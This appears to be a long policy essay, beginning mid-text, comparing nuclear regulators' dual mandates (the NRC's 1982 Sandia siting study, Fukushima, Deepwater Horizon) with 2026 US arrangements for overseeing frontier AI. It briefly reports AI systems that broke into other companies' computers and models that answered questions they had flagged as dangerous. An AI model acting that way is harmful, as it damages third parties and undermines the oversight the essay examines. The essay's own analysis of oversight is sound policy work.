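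*Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues, 1982) assumed the same 1,120-megawatt reactor at each of 91 US sites, whatever was really there. It used each site's population and wind patterns, along with hourly records from 29 weather stations. The NRC's staff specified five possible radioactive releases. In the largest, the core melted, every safety system failed and the containment had a large breach, which was close to the accident Brookhaven had assumed in 1964. But Sandia's computer program, an improved version of the one from the Reactor Safety Study, ran the same release through many different weather conditions to produce a range of death tolls for each site and the probability of each toll.

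The NRC's staff estimated the chance of the worst result by multiplying four probabilities.

| Event | Chance, if the previous event has happened | Combined chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The core melts | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| A large release follows | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one person dies soon afterward | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Weather and population combine in the worst way | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

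*The NRC staff's estimate for a typical site.*

Results for Allens Creek, a proposed plant in Texas, show that the worst case could be far from the average. After the largest release there, the chance that nobody would die early was 89 percent. The average was about 31 early deaths, and the maximum, or "peak," was about 7,400. The peak occurred in about one of every 41,000 such releases, so it contributed only about 0.18 deaths to the average, or less than 1 percent.

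This supports Sandia's reason for leaving the peaks out of its tables. In *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports* (1982), a letter to the NRC's chairman, Sandia National Laboratories said that it had not tabulated them because in its judgment they had "no practical significance." For comparing sites, it was largely right, since an average over many kinds of weather is a better guide than one extreme case. But an official deciding how much insurance to require, or how large an evacuation to plan for, has more reason to care about the extremes.

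### How the worst cases came out

Sandia gave the NRC the full computer output on microfiche in 1981. On June 18, 1982, Steven Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists asked the NRC for the results for every US site. The NRC also gave the output to the staff of a House subcommittee led by Representative Edward Markey. On November 1, the subcommittee released the peak figures and the *Washington Post* printed a table of them. The peak at Indian Point, north of New York City, was about 50,000 early deaths. *Markey Elects to Release Reactor Risks* (Science News, 1982) credited Markey with the decision to publish. On November 2, Sholly filed another request, this time for the same output that Markey's staff had.

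The newsletter *Nuclear Monitor* later described this as a disclosure that Markey and the Union of Concerned Scientists had forced on the NRC. The 1982 documents support part of that account. Sholly was still asking for the output more than four months after his first request, and the public first saw the table because of Congress and a newspaper. But Sandia said omitting the peaks was its own decision, and none of the 1982 documents shows the NRC ordering it to omit them. The NRC itself had also given the figures to Congress.

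On November 15, Robert Bernero, who directed the NRC's risk analysis, sent the raw results to the agency's public reading room (Bernero 1982, *Transmittal of Information on Sandia National Labs' Siting Guidance Study*). His staff attached a notice warning that the data did not describe the risk at actual plants. The NRC's record of the transfer lists about 450 sheets of microfiche, which an independent expert could have understood but few other members of the public could.

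The study itself came out in December. It included average deaths and injuries for each of the 91 sites and graphs showing the probability of much higher tolls, but no table of the worst cases for each plant. Sandia explained in its summary that the highest tolls usually came from rain washing the radioactive cloud onto a town or city, and that early deaths could occur up to 25 miles away.

The NRC had also published similar extremes before. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982), a staff briefing for the commissioners on November 10, listed a Sandia report from 1978, an NRC report on Indian Point from 1980 and twenty environmental statements. It also cited a letter that John Ahearne, then the NRC's chairman, had sent to Senator Ribicoff on December 31, 1980. Ahearne was commenting on proposals to change the Price-Anderson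 insurance limit, and he gave these estimates:

| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Property damage, 1974 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0 to 5,000 | $2 million to $2 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 700 to 50,000 | $8 billion to $100 billion |

When the AEC faced the same question about the same law in 1965, it told Congress only that the damage could be "substantially more" than in WASH-740. The letter to Ribicoff is the best evidence that separation changed something. The NRC could do its job without Price-Anderson, so it had less reason to hide the size of the risk that the insurance covered. Even with the numbers, Congress did not raise the liability limit substantially until 1988.

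| | The AEC's update, 1964-65 | The NRC's siting study, 1981-82 |
|---|---|---|
| Main report | Never finished | Published in December 1982 |
| Worst-case figures in it | None | Graphs, but no table by plant |
| Information for Congress | A two-page letter without figures | The full computer output |
| Time until the public could see the working figures | About eight years | About a year |

Sandia belonged to the Department of Energy, which promoted nuclear power, so the NRC still depended on a promoter's laboratories. There is no sign that the department influenced what Sandia left out. Factors other than separation could also explain the difference from 1965. More than one congressional committee oversaw the NRC, the public could use the Freedom of Information Act, and the Reactor Safety Study had just been publicly corrected. Any of these might have made the AEC more open too, if it had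 survived.

### How the NRC defended the study

The NRC first reacted much as the AEC had in the past. At the November briefing its staff said the figures were "not a cause for great public concern" and gave further assurance that existing siting policy was acceptable. They said the peaks were extremely improbable and probably overstated.

The staff had good technical arguments. Sandia thought the assumed release might be ten times too large, and that a tenfold cut would reduce average early deaths by a factor of a hundred or more. Radiation kills quickly only above a certain dose, and a smaller release would leave many more people below it. Writing for the utilities' research institute in *Realistic Estimates of the Consequences of Nuclear Accidents*, Levenson and Rahn (1980) had argued that both sides in the nuclear debate fought over probabilities and neither had established how large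 the worst realistic release could be. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge had made a similar complaint about Brookhaven's assumptions in 1964. Later research mostly supported these arguments, and in 2012 the NRC concluded that its early consequence studies had been far too pessimistic.

Some of the press coverage was also wrong. The *Post* gave about $300 billion as the damage from the worst accident at one Indian Point reactor. Sandia explained that the number was for calculating the expected cost of accidents over the plant's remaining 34 years. Multiplied by a one in 100,000 chance, it came to about $3 million. A later copy of the table from CCNR, a Canadian group opposed to nuclear power, adds figures in brackets that are three to four times higher than Sandia's. According to the group, the Reactor Safety Study had found that different criteria for collecting data would raise the estimates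 by that much.

The one-in-a-billion estimate was less secure than the staff made it sound. They admitted that its exact value was quite uncertain, but said it was "beyond reasonable dispute" that the value was very low. The weather part of the estimate rested on years of records, but the one in 100,000 chance of a large release came mostly from the kind of calculation that the NRC had told its staff in 1979 not to rely on without adequate data. The Union of Concerned Scientists later argued that such studies also assumed plant workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

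The NRC also put off the decision the study was meant to inform. Its staff wanted to wait for better estimates of how much radioactivity would escape, which they expected in 1983. The agency did not finish revising its siting rules until 1996. Waiting for data was defensible, but tighter rules would also have raised questions about plants the NRC had already licensed near cities. Any regulator that has licensed plants has a reason to defend those decisions, even if it has no duty to help the industry.

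By 1987 the NRC was volunteering unwelcome results more readily. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that an NRC study of five types of plant found none that offered "high confidence" that a severe accident would not cause an early release of radiation. The NRC published the study as a draft, the first version of the one that replaced Rasmussen's, and gave the public 150 days to comment.

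### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, founded in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and officials moved between promotional and safety jobs. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 meters high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for one of about 6 meters. The water disabled the backup power, and the cores of three reactors melted.

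Two official inquiries into the Fukushima accident published their final reports in July 2012. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the company. It found that the safety agency and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power, but that the agency had not made the company act. The government's own committee, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, put more emphasis on poor preparation for severe accidents and for an earthquake and tsunami striking together. It also called for a more independent regulator.

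This is the strongest support outside the United States for the view that a regulator is weakened when promotion and regulation are combined. The safety agency had specific information about a serious hazard, and its parent ministry wanted the reactors to keep running. But the Kurokawa commission also found serious failures at the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body outside the industry ministry. In the early 1990s, one of its working groups considered whether plants had to prepare for a long loss of power. The group asked the utilities to help write the explanation of why plants did not have to. The companies knew far more about their plants than the officials did, and moving the officials to another part of the government had not changed that.

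Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry. In November 2024 the new regulator refused to let the second reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The AEC's staff had dropped a ban on such sites from its draft rules in 1969, after the agency's promotional division objected. However, the Japanese decision came after a disaster that had changed public opinion as well as the organization of government, so separation does not explain all of the difference.

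### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

The US Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, had a somewhat different conflict. From 1982 it leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. More drilling meant more money for the government, which collected billions of dollars in a typical year.

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. In January 2011, a commission appointed by President Barack Obama reported that the immediate causes were mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It thought these mistakes reflected poor risk management across the industry. It also found that the government had long put revenue ahead of safety, and that its regulators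 lacked the money, training and technical knowledge to oversee deepwater drilling.

A pressure test shortly before the blowout shows why expertise mattered. The test was meant to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well had sealed it. The readings indicated that it had not, but the crew and BP's managers on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation and continued. The agency's rules did not require this test or say how to interpret it. Splitting the agency would not by itself have given its staff the knowledge to write such a rule, though a regulator with no interest in revenue might have demanded more money for engineers and then written one.

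The Interior Department divided the agency within months, and by October 2011 it had separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The new safety bureau issued stricter well control rules in 2016, then relaxed some of them in 2019 under a different president. Separation removed the revenue work from the safety staff but did not protect them from an administration that wanted more drilling.

Regulating and promoting nuclear power within the same body does not always lead to disaster. France built most of its reactors while its nuclear safety office was inside the industry ministry, and it did not create a fully independent regulator until 2006. None of those reactors had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. This may reflect good engineering, strong technical staff or luck, but it means a dual mandate is at most one cause of accidents among several.

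### The case against a separate regulator

Opponents of separation argue that a regulator with no stake in a technology is biased toward demanding too much safety, because its officials answer only for nuclear accidents. If a reactor it approved has an accident, everyone can see the mistake, but if it delays or prevents a safe reactor, the people who breathe pollution from a coal plant instead will never know the regulator was involved.

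Markandya and Wilkinson, in a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If a one-year delay meant burning coal under those conditions instead, it would cause nearly 200 deaths. The toll would be much lower if cleaner coal plants or gas replaced the reactor, and close to zero if the country didn't need the electricity. Nobody at the NRC had the job of making this comparison when deciding on a license.

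The NRC considers costs in some decisions. It has long put a dollar value on avoiding a given dose of radiation, which it can use to decide whether an extra safety measure is worthwhile. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not consider cost when deciding what the law's basic standard of adequate protection required, but could do so for improvements beyond that standard. But the calculation mainly compares the expense of a safety measure with the radiation it prevents, and does not normally include pollution from the power plant that would run in the reactor's place.

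Devanney makes a related objection in *TMI Lessons*, that one of the Three Mile Island inquiries took it as an axiom that such an accident was intolerable, even though it caused no detectable radiation harm to the public. He has a point that a ruined reactor is not the same as a public disaster. But half the core had melted, and the investigators had good reason to want the next accident to stop well before the containment was the only protection left.

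Orders for US reactors had already fallen sharply when the NRC opened in January 1975, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they eventually canceled every one they ordered between 1975 and the end of the century. Critics often blame the NRC for the collapse of reactor construction, but the timing does not fit very well. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in a 2016 comparison of seven countries that the cost of US reactors was already rising steeply for plants begun in the late 1960s, under the AEC.

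The NRC probably added to the cost of plants that were under construction in 1979. After the Three Mile Island accident it changed its requirements, and builders had to redesign and replace equipment. But slow work, poor management and high interest rates also raised costs, so it is difficult to say how much of the increase came from regulation and how much of that spending made the plants usefully safer.

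Recent projects show the same mixture of causes. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, said it had spent about $500 million and two million hours of work getting its first design through the NRC, before it had anything to sell. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, but that November NuScale and a group of western utilities canceled the first plant after the estimated price of its electricity had risen by about half. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC took about four years to license two new reactors, and the builders then took more than a decade to finish them, at more than twice the original estimate.

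Regulators do ignore benefits, but Congress can address this without giving them a duty to promote the technology. It can tell a safety agency to count the technology's benefits and show its calculations, as many US agencies do with the costs and benefits of their rules. An official who must count the lives saved by replacing coal can still conclude that a particular reactor is unsafe, whereas one whose agency has to get more reactors built has a reason to avoid that conclusion.

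### Changes since 2024

Congress moved some way toward the critics in the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to revise its mission statement to say it would work efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the agency adopted a new statement that describes its work as protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. The new mission is weaker than the AEC's duty to encourage wide participation in atomic energy, because a regulator can avoid unnecessary limits without seeking a larger industry. However, Congress left the NRC to decide which limits are unnecessary.

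President Donald Trump went further in an executive order on May 23, 2025. He accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from remote risks without considering the drawbacks of that caution. The order set a goal of increasing US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It gave the NRC at most eighteen months to decide on an application for a new reactor and until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. It also directed the NRC to reconsider its basic assumptions about the harm from low doses of radiation, and to reduce the ACRS, the outside experts who had often been more cautious than the AEC, to the minimum the law allowed.

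Deadlines are reasonable in themselves, since a slow review is not always careful. The capacity goal is more concerning, because it gives officials who judge safety a target for how much the industry should grow. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without citing any of the grounds for removal in the 1974 Act. Commissioners who can lose their jobs for disagreeing with the President will find it harder to refuse a license to a project he supports.

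A second order issued the same day expanded the role of the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power and can authorize certain test reactors without an NRC license. William Stratton of the ACRS had warned about this arrangement in 1974, when he asked Congress to require outside safety reviews of ERDA's experimental reactors. Trump told the department to approve at least three private test reactors outside its laboratories and aimed to have them running by July 4, 2026. In August 2025 the department chose eleven projects for the program.

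In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors and shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. The new rules were hundreds of pages shorter and loosened some requirements on radiation exposure, environmental protection and security. The department said that removing unnecessary rules would help innovation without reducing safety. Some of the old rules may well have been unnecessary, but outside experts could not check that while the new ones were unpublished.

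The order on the NRC also required the agency to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested, and not to reopen risks those departments had already examined. If the NRC follows that instruction closely, a department that promotes nuclear power will have made some of the safety judgments behind a commercial license.

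## AI bodies that would both advance and regulate the technology

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have one body both advance the technology and judge its safety. Most concern frontier AI, the largest and most capable models. Developers make these models in training runs, which use thousands of specialized chips for months to adjust billions of numbers called weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, so developers and governments have security reasons to keep some of the work secret.

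The US government has also begun to oversee AI through offices that are under orders to keep the country ahead in AI. As of December 2026, this oversight was mostly voluntary and very different from the AEC's licensing system, but it raised the same question of who controls unwelcome findings.

### A government project or a partnership

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She notes proposals for a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project and for a research organization like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the simplest kind of government project, the state would own the models, test them and decide which ones to use or release. Its director would be responsible both for safety and for finishing before a rival country. Unless the law provided otherwise, the director would also control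 the test results and would probably keep them secret.

Zaidi and Dafoe argued in a 2021 study, cited by Hatz, that secrecy can severely damage an organization's own deliberations. The AEC had this problem even without formal secrecy, because its commissioners heard about the accident update so late.

The United States already has a government AI program, though with a narrower aim. A federal website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes the Genesis Mission, which joins fifteen agencies with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's laboratories to use AI in science. The same page says that "America is in a race" and that the country intends to win it. The laboratories' expertise in weapons and computing would be valuable for testing AI. But if Congress had the department judge commercial models, it would be testing a technology that it was also helping to spread,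 as the AEC's Division of Reactor Development did.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership instead. The United States, its allies and AI companies would jointly carry out the largest training runs at heavily secured sites. They would begin with a pilot project, increase the investment gradually and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or to one country. He also expected the cost to push companies towards such a partnership. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, and another increase of that size by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars, which he thought almost no company could raise.

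Belfield pairs this with national regulation. Companies would notify the government before a large training run and might later need its approval. Government safety institutes and other independent testers would examine the model, and regulators could refuse to let a company release it. The testers and regulators could therefore stay outside the partnership. But the same governments would fund both the partnership and its oversight, and once the partnership had absorbed its competitors, a regulator who rejected its next model would be stopping the country's main AI program. The partners would see the test results first, and each could have a reason to withhold alarming ones. The companies could lose customers, and the governments might not want rivals to learn about a weakness.

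### An international agency with two duties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, also has a dual mandate. Under its statute, it must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure as far as it can that countries do not use its help for military purposes. The International AI Agency that Belfield proposes would likewise promote research and share the benefits of AI while developing safeguards and checking that countries followed them. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and might later inspect data centers. Under a separate agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

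The IAEA's two duties conflict less than the AEC's did. Its inspectors check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license the reactors. Promotion can help with enforcement, because a country that wants nuclear technology has a reason to accept inspectors. Belfield's offer of chips would give countries a similar reason.

However, his agency would also have to judge whether each country was regulating frontier models well enough, which is closer to what the AEC's regulators did. Companies or national projects would build the models and national bodies would test them, but the agency would decide whether those tests met its standard. If the agency withdrew a country's certification, that country would lose access to chips, and so to the benefits the agency was supposed to spread.

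An AI agency would also have difficulty deciding what to publish. The IAEA gives its member governments a confidential annual report on safeguards and publishes a much shorter statement. An AI agency would probably need some confidentiality too, since test results can reveal trade secrets or show attackers what to try. But if it followed the IAEA's rule, outside scientists would have to trust the summary without seeing the full report.

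A more ambitious plan would have a single body both build and control the technology. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international body with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities, and Hatz describes a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the idea for new technologies. A monopoly would end the race between countries, but nobody outside it would have comparable models to check its claims against. The Soviet Union rejected the American version of the nuclear plan. In another work Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the rejection to a belief that the plan would lock in US dominance.

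### What the United States had in December 2026

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a small center for testing AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence." On its web page *Super intelligence*, updated that month, NIST describes its work as both "driving research and development" and testing.

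The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, found the center in poor condition in November. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the news agency that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

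The government has also not published some of its testing plans. On August 3 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests would cover the models' ability to hack. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework, the measures it would use or a starting date.

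On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The signatories are to meet and develop common standards.

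The accord is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were among those who attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). There is no government auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

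At a December 3 meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by the same day.

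The officials came from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff. In the announcement, which Townhall printed in *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump told the Force to ensure that the country "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. This is a dual mandate, though a president's announcement does not have the force of a statute.

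The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to recommend what the government's role should be. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. It is also building a system for developers to report hacks, security breaches and other failures. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification." But according to Cybernews, in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter calls for strengthening the government's response under agencies' existing powers.

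The Justice Department has also given both duties to one body. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, in the National Law Review, describes an October 13 memorandum that set up a task force to coordinate prosecutions involving AI and to advise on proposals that "promote SI innovation without burdensome regulation." At its request, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI case and before they bring charges. Prosecutors often need such coordination, but these coordinators also have a policy goal that a case against an AI company could hinder.

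| | Who checks the models | Who gets the findings | Who can publish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department center | Its own staff, sometimes with a private partner | The department and, informally, the White House | The center, which has stopped publishing safety reports |
| White House accord | The developer and an auditor it hires | A committee of the developer's board | The developer, which has no duty to |
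| Super Intelligence Force | Developers, who report their own failures | The Force's leaders and the President | The White House |

*US oversight of frontier AI in December 2026. Private companies build the models in all three cases.*

### How a finding could get lost

The AEC's promotional division decided which safety experiments to fund, and it stopped some that had produced worrying results. Under the accord, each AI developer chooses its own auditor. Companies also hire their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow common standards, and a regulator can punish them. AI auditing has no equivalent yet. According to the Associated Press, developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them.

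In a government AI project, safety tests and training would compete for the same chips. A director in a hurry could save time by running fewer tests, much as Milton Shaw moved safety funding from ordinary reactors to the breeder. An international agency would avoid this only if the countries with the most advanced AI did not supply most of its budget.

Clifford Beck asked the nuclear industry both to check the accident drafts and to advise on publishing them. An AI evaluator has good reason to ask the developer to check its findings, because the developer knows the model best and may need time to fix a weakness before attackers hear about it. But asking the developer whether to publish gives it influence over what the public learns. The accord gives the developer even more control, because the auditor reports to the developer's own board and none of the four commitments requires the developer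 to show anyone else the results.

The government's center has let a company do some of its publishing. In October Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the center, and FedScoop described the results in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about thirty frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they had classified a question as potentially dangerous, an unwelcome finding that nevertheless became public. But Meta, which makes some of the models that such tests are meant to evaluate, agreed in 2025 to buy 49 percent of Scale. Scale is also keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, which is sensible but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

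The AEC gave Congress a two-page letter instead of the accident study. Under the AI arrangements, the fullest reports go to company boards and the White House, and members of Congress have had to ask why the Commerce center went quiet. If developers report their failures promptly, the Force could know much more about AI accidents than the Joint Committee knew about reactor accidents. What Congress learns would then depend on officials the President has told to keep the country in the lead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy.

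An AI study may be easier to leave unfinished than the reactor study was. Developers keep changing a model after they release it, so an office can truthfully say that it tested an old version and has started again. The center's silence may have a simpler cause. Losing two directors in a few months would disrupt any small office, and the Associated Press did not report that anyone ordered the center to stop publishing.

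Deadlines help, but the Force's deadlines for the accord cover hiring auditors, setting standards and holding meetings, not publishing results. Belfield's plan for regulators to authorize each high-risk release would put more pressure on the company to finish the report, because it could not sell its model until the tests were complete, although it would also want the report to favor approval.

### The case for joining the duties

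The builders of a complicated technology usually understand its failures best, and a testing office with $10 million a year will struggle to hire them away from companies that pay far more. Some people told the Associated Press that moving the center closer to Trump could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more support. A neglected regulator is not usefully independent, as the AEC's overworked staff showed in the 1960s.

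Access is a stronger argument. Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may see only what the company chooses to show. Belfield expects independent testers to need special access to a model, perhaps including its weights. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon may also require classified knowledge. Security matters too. Belfield cites a scale from RAND, a research institute, with five levels of protection against theft. In 2024 he wrote that no company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Defending against foreign governments would probably require help from intelligence agencies.

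But a body can have this access without a duty to promote AI. Congress could give a separate evaluator the legal power to examine unreleased models, and staff with security clearances. It did something similar in 1974, when it required ERDA to open its laboratories to the NRC. A regulator with such powers would still depend on developers for some information, but could require them to provide it.

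Clayton's argument rests mainly on the need for speed. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "not being first" would increase the risks from adversaries, and that leading would leave the country better placed to deal with them. If he is right, promotion is a safety measure, and an office that both promotes and regulates AI can weigh the danger of a model against the danger of falling behind. But this reasoning could be used to justify almost any release, since there is nearly always a competitor. Speed also has drawbacks, as the AEC's hurried 1971 rules on emergency cooling showed.

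Clayton expects oversight of AI to develop through discussion with companies. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, in The News International, reports that he gave the example of risk models in finance, which firms developed in cooperation with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton chaired that commission from 2017 to 2020 and knows the example well, but this kind of cooperation has gone badly before. In 2004 the commission began a voluntary program that let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. By September 2008 Lehman Brothers had failed and other banks had sold themselves or become ordinary bank holding companies. Christopher Cox, then the commission's chairman, said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and ended the program.

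Supporters of close cooperation have proposed safeguards, such as the accord's outside auditors and board committees. Belfield suggests that companies submit a structured argument, with evidence, that a training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for a power plant. Outside experts could check this more easily than a general assurance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for "verifiable evidence" instead of faith in institutions. For that to work, someone other than the developer and its government partner must be able to see the evidence, even when it is unfavorable.

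### Whether nuclear history is a useful guide

Private companies build most frontier AI with their own money, whereas the AEC owned the laboratories that did most reactor safety research. A US AI agency therefore has less of its own work to defend, and its officials can more easily criticize a model. But they also start with less information, because the companies own much of the evidence. A government worried about losing an AI race may still protect those companies as the AEC protected reactor builders.

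Developers also publish some of their own test results, whereas the AEC did not publish its most alarming estimates. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it will publish its models' perplexity over time, even though competitors could use the information. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the nearest thing it has to a model's IQ. The company also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards.

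This is more openness than the AEC showed in 1965, but OpenAI chose what to disclose. Perplexity measures a model's ability, not how likely it is to cause harm. With several companies in the field, one can expose another's failures, which nobody could do to the AEC. But companies can also agree to keep quiet about a shared problem, as the coal and nuclear industries did when they stopped criticizing each other's hazards.

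The evidence is also different. Brookhaven had to estimate an accident that had never happened, while AI developers have already disclosed cases in which their systems broke into other companies' computers. Overseers can count and study these failures, but the failures are a poor guide to much larger catastrophes. Anyone estimating the chance of those catastrophes will have about as little data as the AEC had.

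Many researchers doubt that nuclear history has much to offer AI policy, and Hatz collects their objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has only one. Software is harder to detect than a weapons program, and private companies play a much larger part in AI. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the technology is changing quickly in ways that are hard to predict.

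Several of these objections are mainly about nuclear weapons and the treaties that limit them. The difficulty of detection is a serious problem for an international AI agency. Belfield answers that the largest training runs need enormous data centers, which may use five gigawatts of power by 2030, and chips that very few companies can make. He concedes that his plans would be much less useful if developers could spread the work across many sites or no longer needed so much computing. These problems don't affect a domestic agency that already knows which companies to inspect.

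The range of AI's uses is a better reason to be cautious about copying the AEC or the NRC. One agency could license every power reactor, but no single agency could sensibly approve every use of AI in hospitals, banks and schools. The comparison works best for the few companies making frontier models, of which Belfield estimates there are between five and ten. AI also changes quickly, so a rule as detailed as the AEC's limits on fuel temperature could be out of date before an AI regulator finished writing it.

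Disagreement about the risks of AI makes the AEC's experience more relevant, since the AEC's experts could not agree on the chance of a reactor catastrophe either. When the evidence is weak, officials have to rely on judgment, and an agency's other goals can influence that judgment even if no one falsifies a result.

Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but it makes the analogy hard to test, because both similarities and differences count in its favor. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that an office that tests AI could mute its findings the way the AEC did. The AEC used its control of budgets, drafts, summaries and publication, and none of those methods depended on the physics of reactors. The history of one agency cannot show whether an AI office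 would do the same, or how often that happens.
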